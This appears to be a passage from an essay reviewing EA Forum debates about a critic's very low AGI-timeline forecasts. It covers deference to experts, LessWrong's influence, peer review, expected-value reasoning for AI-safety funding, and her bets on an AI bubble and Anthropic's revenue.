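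Mathers answered that Hinduism, like crystal healing, conflicts with the scientific picture of the world, whereas AGI would break no known law of physics. Mathers also said that the argument was never meant to rely on LessWrong. The prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell take the danger seriously, and even well-known sceptics such as Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun often suggest timelines of about twenty years. Bouchard mentions in a footnote that Hinton's range is five to twenty years.

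A list of famous names is a poor sample, and Mathers granted that it isn't obvious how much expertise such predictions reflect. Mathers also gave some weight to the AI companies' forecasts, but another commenter objected that a company may go bankrupt if it admits that AGI is far off. The surveys are better evidence because they include lesser-known researchers. Neither the survey results nor the views of the sceptics on the list come anywhere near 0.01%.

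Bouchard also objected that a claim such as "2% within ten years" is unfalsifiable, because people who made it could still think they were right if AGI didn't arrive. This is nearly true of 2%. They would have given ten years without AGI a 98% chance, and Bouchard would have given it almost 100%, so that outcome would hardly favour her. But somebody who said 60% would have given it only a 40% chance, so it would favour Bouchard by about two and a half to one. Waiting ten years would therefore test the high forecasts, which are the ones she most wants to discredit.

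### LessWrong or Oxford

Bouchard puts much of the blame on LessWrong, and on the effective altruists who let the two communities mix. She says the site teaches people to distrust universities, scientific institutions and journalism, and to rely on its own community instead. She later explained that she was talking mainly about standards. She thinks LessWrong's influence led effective altruists to accept works as flawed as AI 2027 and "Situational Awareness", whether or not it also led them to care about AI.

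Her most careful evidence concerns the pandemic. Some LessWrong users say their community saw covid-19 coming before others did, and people cite such successes as a reason to trust its views on AI. In December 2025, Bouchard compared the site's posts from early 2020 with news from the same period. On 2 February, the New York Times reported that many leading experts expected a pandemic. American health authorities warned of severe disruption on 25 February, and LessWrong's most prominent call to prepare came three days later.

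Several Forum users defended the site. Ben West said that its members had been unusually willing to act on the risk, and that one made a 700% return by betting on it. Byrnes agreed that LessWrong hadn't outdone virologists or people who stockpile for disasters, but thought it had done far better than the general public. Linch cited warnings from late January, including one on the EA Forum. Bouchard replied that any large group will contain a few early worriers, and Linch asked why the same didn't apply to her single newspaper article. Bouchard's timeline considerably weakens the claim that LessWrong was ahead of the authorities, but it doesn't show that the site's standards were worse than other people's.

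Mathers, who was in Oxford when EA began, remembers a different origin for its interest in AI. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who studied threats to humanity's survival, knew MacAskill and Ord when they were founding the movement, and his Future of Humanity Institute was down the corridor. By 2014 at the latest, people there were discussing AI as a candidate for the most important cause. Bostrom was also in regular contact with Yudkowsky, so Mathers couldn't say who had influenced whom. But the Oxford group was much more cautious about timelines. MacAskill's 2022 book cited an estimate of only an 8% chance of AGI by 2036.

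In this history, confidence in an early date came mostly from LessWrong and the general concern about AI came from Oxford, which supports part of Bouchard's account. Neither origin explains why short timelines became common in EA when they did, since LessWrong had existed for more than a decade by then. The surveyed researchers also brought their dates forward between 2022 and 2023, and few of them can have done so because of LessWrong. Bouchard herself says ChatGPT probably had a lot to do with the change.

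Linch thought the inquiry was misplaced. Linch wrote that effective altruists believe AGI is reasonably likely soon mainly because the best available evidence favours it, and that they would take AI seriously by now even if they had never met Bostrom or anyone from LessWrong. Linch compared explaining the belief by its history to explaining Google's reliance on advertising by its purchase of an advertising company, when the economics of search would have led there anyway. Linch worried that this would persuade only people who already agreed.

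Bouchard replied that the two kinds of explanation don't compete. A woman may believe in evolution because it is true and also because she learned about it in biology class. This is correct, so the history of the belief in short timelines can't show that the belief is wrong. The history does matter to people who defer, since they are using other people's belief as evidence and need to know how those people formed it. It matters much less to somebody who has examined the evidence directly.

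### Peer review and "EA 1.0"

In *EA organizations should pay experts to peer review their paper drafts* (26 May), Bouchard (2026) proposed as a remedy that organisations pay outside specialists to comment on research plans as well as finished drafts. Reviewing the plans would let the specialists catch mistakes before the research was done. She thought this would have improved METR's time-horizon research, and that better papers would persuade more people outside EA.

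The post contained a mistake that a reviewer might have caught. Bouchard recommended a service that promised reviews within ten days, believing it belonged to the academic publisher Wiley. Clara Torres Latorre, a mathematician, supported the general idea but wrote that review in mathematics usually takes at least six months. She then looked at the website and found no connection to Wiley. Bouchard thanked her and corrected the post about two hours later.

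David Thorstad, a philosopher and critic of EA's work on existential risk, said that Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, used to commission academic reviews of its reports but didn't always act on the unfavourable ones. Bouchard accepted his point that reviews are useless if nobody acts on them. Another commenter recalled that journal review had taken the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, a lot of time without much improving the paper or its reputation.

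Some people who don't share her forecast support the idea. *Idea: Pay experts to provide detailed critiques*, another Forum post, suggests paying outsiders to answer the main claims about AI risk point by point. The Unjournal, which Bouchard has praised, already pays experts to evaluate research that matters to EA. Reviewers could have asked METR to say more clearly which task times were estimates. They couldn't have said when AGI will arrive, but readers who defer to a paper would at least know that someone independent had checked it.

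Her next proposal was much less popular. In *EA 1.0 vs. EA 2.0*, Bouchard (2026) suggested using "EA 1.0" for the movement before 2013, which focused on global poverty, and "EA 2.0" for the movement since 2017, which focuses on AI, existential risk and longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. She wanted the terms because critics of the AI work are often told how rigorous GiveWell is, although GiveWell evaluates global health charities and was not what they had criticised.

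That confusion is real, but the labels are a poor way to fix it. The user dan.pandori preferred to name the causes, and Bouchard answered fairly that many people work on AI safety without being longtermists. "AI safety" would have been clearer still. The numbers also suggest a clean break between two periods, which doesn't match Mathers's memory of Oxford in 2014. But much of the reaction was to allegations elsewhere in the post about groups connected to EA. Tristan Katz called the post a strawman with deceptively vague wording, and Chris Leong said Bouchard should have introduced the terms neutrally and made her criticisms separately.

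### How the Forum treated her

In December 2025 Bouchard complained that Forum users downvote opinions they dislike. After a few unpopular comments, the site's software had limited her to one comment a day until new ones earned her 25 points. She said some of the downvoted comments were correct, including one about the expert-panel survey. Jason called the limit a "soft suspension" and objected that a few anonymous voters in one thread had imposed it on behalf of everyone. He wanted a moderator to decide such cases. Thomas Kwa of METR thought people often downvoted her for bad reasoning, though he also said voters punish anyone who seems to belong to a rival camp.

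Her posts have done better than this suggests. Of the 20 most recent as of October 2026, 19 had positive scores, most between 8 and 25, and *EA 1.0 vs. EA 2.0* had −7. A long post on self-driving cars reached 56, and her appeal to the movement to rethink AGI when the AI bubble bursts reached 39. These scores show that Forum readers were willing to upvote open disagreement about AGI, but they don't resolve her complaint about the limit, which depended mostly on comments.

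She also says that people accuse her of bad faith. Mjreard did so after she compared preparing for AGI with preparing for an alien invasion. Mjreard's reason was that physics gives good reason to think an invasion very unlikely, while nobody knows the limits of AI progress. That is a good reason to reject the comparison, but it isn't evidence that she was insincere. Mjreard had a better case for saying that she had misdescribed EA's work on AI, since much of it consists of testing current models and studying how they work.

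Critics have a stronger case against Bouchard's accusations of dishonesty. In a comment under the peer-review post, she wrote that EA's media strategy seemed to depend on fooling people, and advised readers to believe nothing from METR without independent confirmation. One commenter called it "low" to accuse METR of deliberate misinformation. METR had disclosed that most of its longer task times were estimates, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to deceive. She had also called the graphs in "Situational Awareness" fabricated, although their main growth rates came from published estimates. Such accusations make it easier for readers to dismiss her, even when she has found a real error.

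## What the critique implies for funding and priorities

Even if Bouchard is right that effective altruists expect AGI too soon, they may still be right to spend money on it, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. Two commenters made this objection under Bouchard's December 2025 post about the AI bubble. Mjreard agreed that the movement overestimates how near AGI is, but thought a 10% chance was more than enough to justify its work. Chappell said the useful question is whether the chance is large enough to warrant precautions, and that ignoring unlikely dangers would be disastrous in aviation or nuclear safety. In a January 2026 post subtitled *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, Chappell argued that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive calls for urgent research and precautions.

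Mathers pointed out that people in EA were ready to bet heavily on AI long before most of them thought AGI was near, so a later arrival of AGI would not by itself remove the case for spending.

Bouchard denied that she wants people to plan only for the most likely future. She argued on 7 December 2025 that the chance of AGI in the next decade is much less than 0.05%, and that nobody knows enough about how AGI will be built to prepare for it usefully. She also argued that preparation will become so much more valuable as knowledge grows that money spent on it now achieves very little by comparison.

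### An expected-value example

Expected value is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Suppose a $10 million project does $1 billion worth of good if AGI arrives within ten years and the work applies to it, and no good otherwise.

| Chance of AGI within ten years | Value if the work is sure to apply | Value if it has a 1-in-20 chance of applying |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 million | $5 million |
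| 1% | $10 million | $500,000 |
| 0.01% | $100,000 | $5,000 |

Replacing Mjreard's 10% with Bouchard's 0.01% cuts the value of the same project a thousandfold, from ten times its cost to a hundredth of it. Her second point lowers the value separately. If today's work has only a 1-in-20 chance of applying to the AGI that people eventually build, the project is worth only half its cost even at 10%.

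The project breaks even at a 1% chance of AGI in the middle column and at 20% in the last one. Anyone whose estimate lies between those figures can ignore Bouchard's forecast, because their decision depends on whether early work is useful and depends little on whether they put the chance at 5% or 10%.

The value placed on success matters too. Someone who counts everyone who would never be born if humanity went extinct might value success at $1 trillion, and then even a 0.01% chance justifies the project if the work is sure to apply. By contrast, a commenter under Chappell's post guessed that the risk of human extinction in the next ten years is one in ten million, and favoured some precautions but did not think more were urgent.

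### Whether anyone can prepare yet

Bouchard illustrated her second point in a Forum comment about humanoid robots in 2050. If the robots are cheap and run free software, they might spread as smartphones did, but if a few companies keep them for themselves, those companies could become dangerously powerful. She argued that nobody can tell today which is more likely, and that a later government could repeal any law passed now. She guessed that six months of study once robots make up 1% of the economy would be worth more than five years of research beforehand.

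Bouchard cites the historical example of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worked for years on the assumption that programmers would write an AI's reasoning by hand. The field then moved to neural networks, which learn from data. She counts at least five proposed routes to AGI and thinks the research that effective altruists fund is relevant to at most one.

Besides testing current models, Mjreard listed company policies on dangerous capabilities and research on export controls and on monitoring computing power. Mathers looked up the seven most recent AI safety and governance grants from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. They included a project by METR and the research organisation RAND on testing for risky capabilities, general support for the Centre for the Governance of AI, and a University of Maryland study of whether LLMs hide their reasoning in code. None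 of the seven was for forecasting. Of the funder's 20 most recent grants, seven went to university research.

Bouchard answered that very little of this makes sense as preparation for AGI. She preferred basic science, arguing that nobody can reduce the risk without understanding how minds work. Mathers thought this was inconsistent. If current models are too different from AGI for anyone to learn about AGI by studying them, it is unclear why more AI science would help.

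The Institute's experience is a fair warning, but researchers now have systems to experiment on, which the Institute lacked. Bouchard says a year of experiments can be worth more than a century of thought. Her objection therefore depends on whether AGI will resemble LLMs, and she concedes that safety research on LLMs might be valuable if it does. Some of the work is also useful without AGI. Testing whether a model helps people carry out cyberattacks is useful today, and if the invented project also did $12 million worth of good in that way, it would be worth funding at any probability. Bouchard's argument is much stronger against work on a theory of how to control a superintelligence, which has no such second use.

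### Whether to wait

Bouchard develops her third point most fully in a post of 6 November 2025 on what she calls the "strategy of procrastination". She was answering two philosophers, Johan Gustafsson and Petra Kosonen, who had considered how people should plan if new technology might let them live for centuries. Bouchard advised waiting, because everybody will find out within a normal lifetime whether they will live that long. She argued that waiting does little harm, whereas preparing for a thousand years and then dying at 80 could waste much of a life. She thinks humanity should likewise plan about a century ahead and keep adjusting.

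But she makes an exception for extinction and for an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, because nobody can adjust a plan afterwards. These are the outcomes people fear from AGI, so the argument for procrastination applies to AGI only if there will be enough warning to act later.

Suppose the invented project would do ten times as much good if it started in five years. Waiting loses out only if AGI arrives before then, so it is the better choice unless more than 90% of the ten-year chance of AGI falls in the first five years. This holds whatever the ten-year chance is, so even someone who puts it at 50% should wait if the tenfold gain is real.

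That gain is Bouchard's guess, though, and it depends on someone being ready to do the work later. Toby Ord, whose estimates of the cost of scaling she relies on, gave an example in 2026. When he met the researcher Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, which it would not have if everyone had waited.

Ord argued that people should plan for a wide range of dates for the arrival of AI powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong. He gives about a one-in-five chance that it will arrive within five years. His median is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three years away to a hundred. He expects the uncertainty to last until such AI is almost here, when only crude measures will be left, so he wants governments to do more to prepare for an early date. But he thinks people already working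 on AI risk may neglect slow projects such as founding organisations. A book takes about five years to have much effect, but a one-in-five chance of being too late removes only a fifth of its expected value.

One commenter, who gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, disagreed about the balance, arguing that work aimed at early AGI usually helps if AGI comes late, while work aimed at late AGI is less often useful if it comes early. Ord partly agrees with Bouchard here, since he expects approaches tailored to today's companies and politicians to lose value as the world changes.

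Ord's estimate of one in five is 2,000 times Bouchard's maximum of 0.01%, and it covers half the period and a somewhat less demanding kind of AI. A wide range like his also fits Bouchard's own emphasis on uncertainty better than 0.01% does.

### What the money could do elsewhere

Mjreard estimated that the movement had a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year, and thought it reasonable to stake these on AI because nobody else was doing effective work on the problem. The Forum user Arepo objected that the same money could go to nuclear disarmament or better international relations. Mjreard answered that expected value calculations already account for this, since money spent on disarmament is also unavailable for AI safety in the 10% of cases where it was needed there.

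Arepo replied that 10% still doesn't settle the matter, because the answer also depends on how likely AGI is after this decade, how likely other catastrophes are, and how much lasting damage they would do. Arepo considered a risk of 1% to 2% a year from other catastrophes defensible. That adds up to between 10% and 18% over a decade, at least as high as Mjreard's chance of AGI, and AGI might not end in catastrophe. This objection is serious, and it doesn't depend on Bouchard's forecast.

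Denkenberger, who is associated with ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people after a global disaster, said the shift toward AI had already forced ALLFED and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute to shrink. Several other organisations, including Global Shield and Good Ancestors, had to move almost entirely to AI. Denkenberger added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund now gives nearly all its money to AI, but admitted to being biased and gave no totals. Bouchard called the news "deeply disturbing". She isn't asking donors to save the money for later, and in December 2025 she published two arguments against patient philanthropy, the practice of investing money now to give it away in the future.

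Spending on AI could also do direct harm. Arepo named proposals to race China, to sabotage other countries' AI projects and to bomb data centres. Mjreard said that very little EA money was likely to go to the people making such proposals. David T thought that even a pause passed by an elected parliament could be a mistake if it blocked systems that would never have become dangerous but would have helped medical research. David T added that effective altruists have backed both a charity that turned into a commercial AI developer and lobbyists who want to stop AI. These can hardly both have been good causes, and both may have been mistakes. If a project makes AGI more dangerous, its expected harm grows with the chance of AGI, so a higher chance is a reason to avoid the project.

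Chappell doubted that overestimating the danger does much damage, because someone who exaggerates climate change and therefore pollutes less has done no harm. Jason answered that AI safety increasingly depends on laws, which need support from outsiders. If those outsiders associate AI safety with predictions of imminent AGI, a crash could ruin the field's credibility. But he acknowledged that policymakers seldom take strong action against something decades away. Advocates can reduce the problem by saying "perhaps 10%" in public if that is what they believe.

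### A crash as an occasion to rethink

Bouchard didn't expect to persuade many people in 2025. She wrote her 5 December post for people to reread after the AI bubble pops. She thought it highly probable that investors were valuing AI companies far above what their products would earn and that prices would eventually have to collapse, but she would not predict when.

Bouchard hoped the crash would make effective altruists as willing to reflect as they were after the collapse of FTX, when many asked what they had got wrong. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's main donors. It failed in 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Bouchard expected neither a moral scandal nor a loss of funding this time, but Henry Stanley, another commenter, pointed out that some future donations from early Anthropic employees might disappear.

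An October 2025 Forum question, *If an AI financial bubble popped how much would that change*, argues that investors are counting on LLMs to raise productivity. If LLMs have fundamental weaknesses and scaling is running out, those investors will be disappointed, and people who expect AGI soon should be too. The main reply was that a bubble can burst for other reasons, such as trouble in Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, or a struggling company's decision to leave the market. A crash would also slow AI research by cutting off its funding, whatever the technology's potential.

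David T noted that the internet kept growing after the dot-com crash, and that belief in imminent AGI never depended on particular companies making a profit. Chappell compared Bouchard's reasoning to blaming an election forecaster because a candidate with a 40% chance won. Bouchard agreed that a crash wouldn't settle the matter and said she only hoped it would make people reconsider.

Her own account of the market makes the inference harder. She told Mathers that investors aren't pricing in AGI and expect fairly ordinary products, such as better spreadsheets and customer support, so a fall in prices would show that those products had disappointed. Bouchard thinks this is still informative, because a technology that can't do ordinary things is unlikely to do everything, though she thinks success at ordinary things proves little. If computers had been unable to play chess, that would have been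 strong evidence against imminent AGI, but there is still no AGI thirty years after IBM's Deep Blue mastered the game.

Bouchard is right that one outcome can be stronger evidence than the other, but only if it is also the less expected one. Suppose somebody gives AGI a 10% chance, thinks a crash is 80% likely, and would lower their AGI estimate to 5% after a crash. Their estimates after each outcome, weighted by how likely that outcome is, must average 10%, so they must raise their estimate to 30% if there is no crash. Anyone who is nearly sure of a crash, as Bouchard is, should therefore change their estimate only a little if it happens and a lot if it doesn't.

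### Her bets

When Bouchard gave her figure of 0.05%, Linch asked whether she would bet on it. She said she would gladly accept large sums if AGI didn't exist by 1 January 2036, and called it "free money", but doubted that such a bet was legal or that anyone would pay.

Jason raised another difficulty, which is that a bet can't distinguish between such small probabilities when the judge might rule wrongly. Suppose the judge has a 2% chance of error, split evenly between the two directions. Somebody who gives AGI a 0.05% chance then has about a 1.05% chance of losing a bet against it, and somebody who gives it a 0.01% chance has about a 1.01% chance of losing, so almost the same odds are fair for both.

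Bouchard has since offered bets on events that are easier to judge, for $20 to a charity of the winner's choice. One is that the AI bubble will pop by 1 January 2034. In the first version, she wins if the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal, the Financial Times and Bloomberg have all reported as news that it popped. A stricter version also requires that no major reliable publication disagrees, that at least 80% of respondents in any reputable survey of experts agree, and that a list of named economists and financiers agrees. She suspects the bubble will pop within three years, but allowed about seven because she had read that companies spread the cost of many AI investments over five to seven years.

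The other bet concerns Anthropic's revenue, which grew 112-fold between 2023 and 2025, according to the company's filing for a stock market listing. Another two years at that rate would bring it to $514 billion in 2027. In *Invitation for bets*, Bouchard wagers that it will stay under half of that, $257 billion.

Bouchard will probably win this bet. For her to lose, Anthropic would have to average about $64 billion a quarter in 2027, nearly four times the $16.8 billion that Reuters reported for the third quarter of 2026. The company reportedly expects no more than $200 billion in 2028. But a win would be little evidence about AGI, because she would still collect her $20 if Anthropic's revenue reached $200 billion in 2027, more than forty times the 2025 figure.

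Share prices alone won't settle either bet. At the end of October 2026 Bouchard recommended an article in which two economists use Anthropic's filing to ask whether $2 trillion is a reasonable valuation. Investors might well pay that much in a bubble, so a high price wouldn't refute her. A fall in AI shares wouldn't by itself win her the bubble bet, because the newspapers she chose must report as fact that the bubble has popped. The revenue bet depends on what customers pay Anthropic in 2027.
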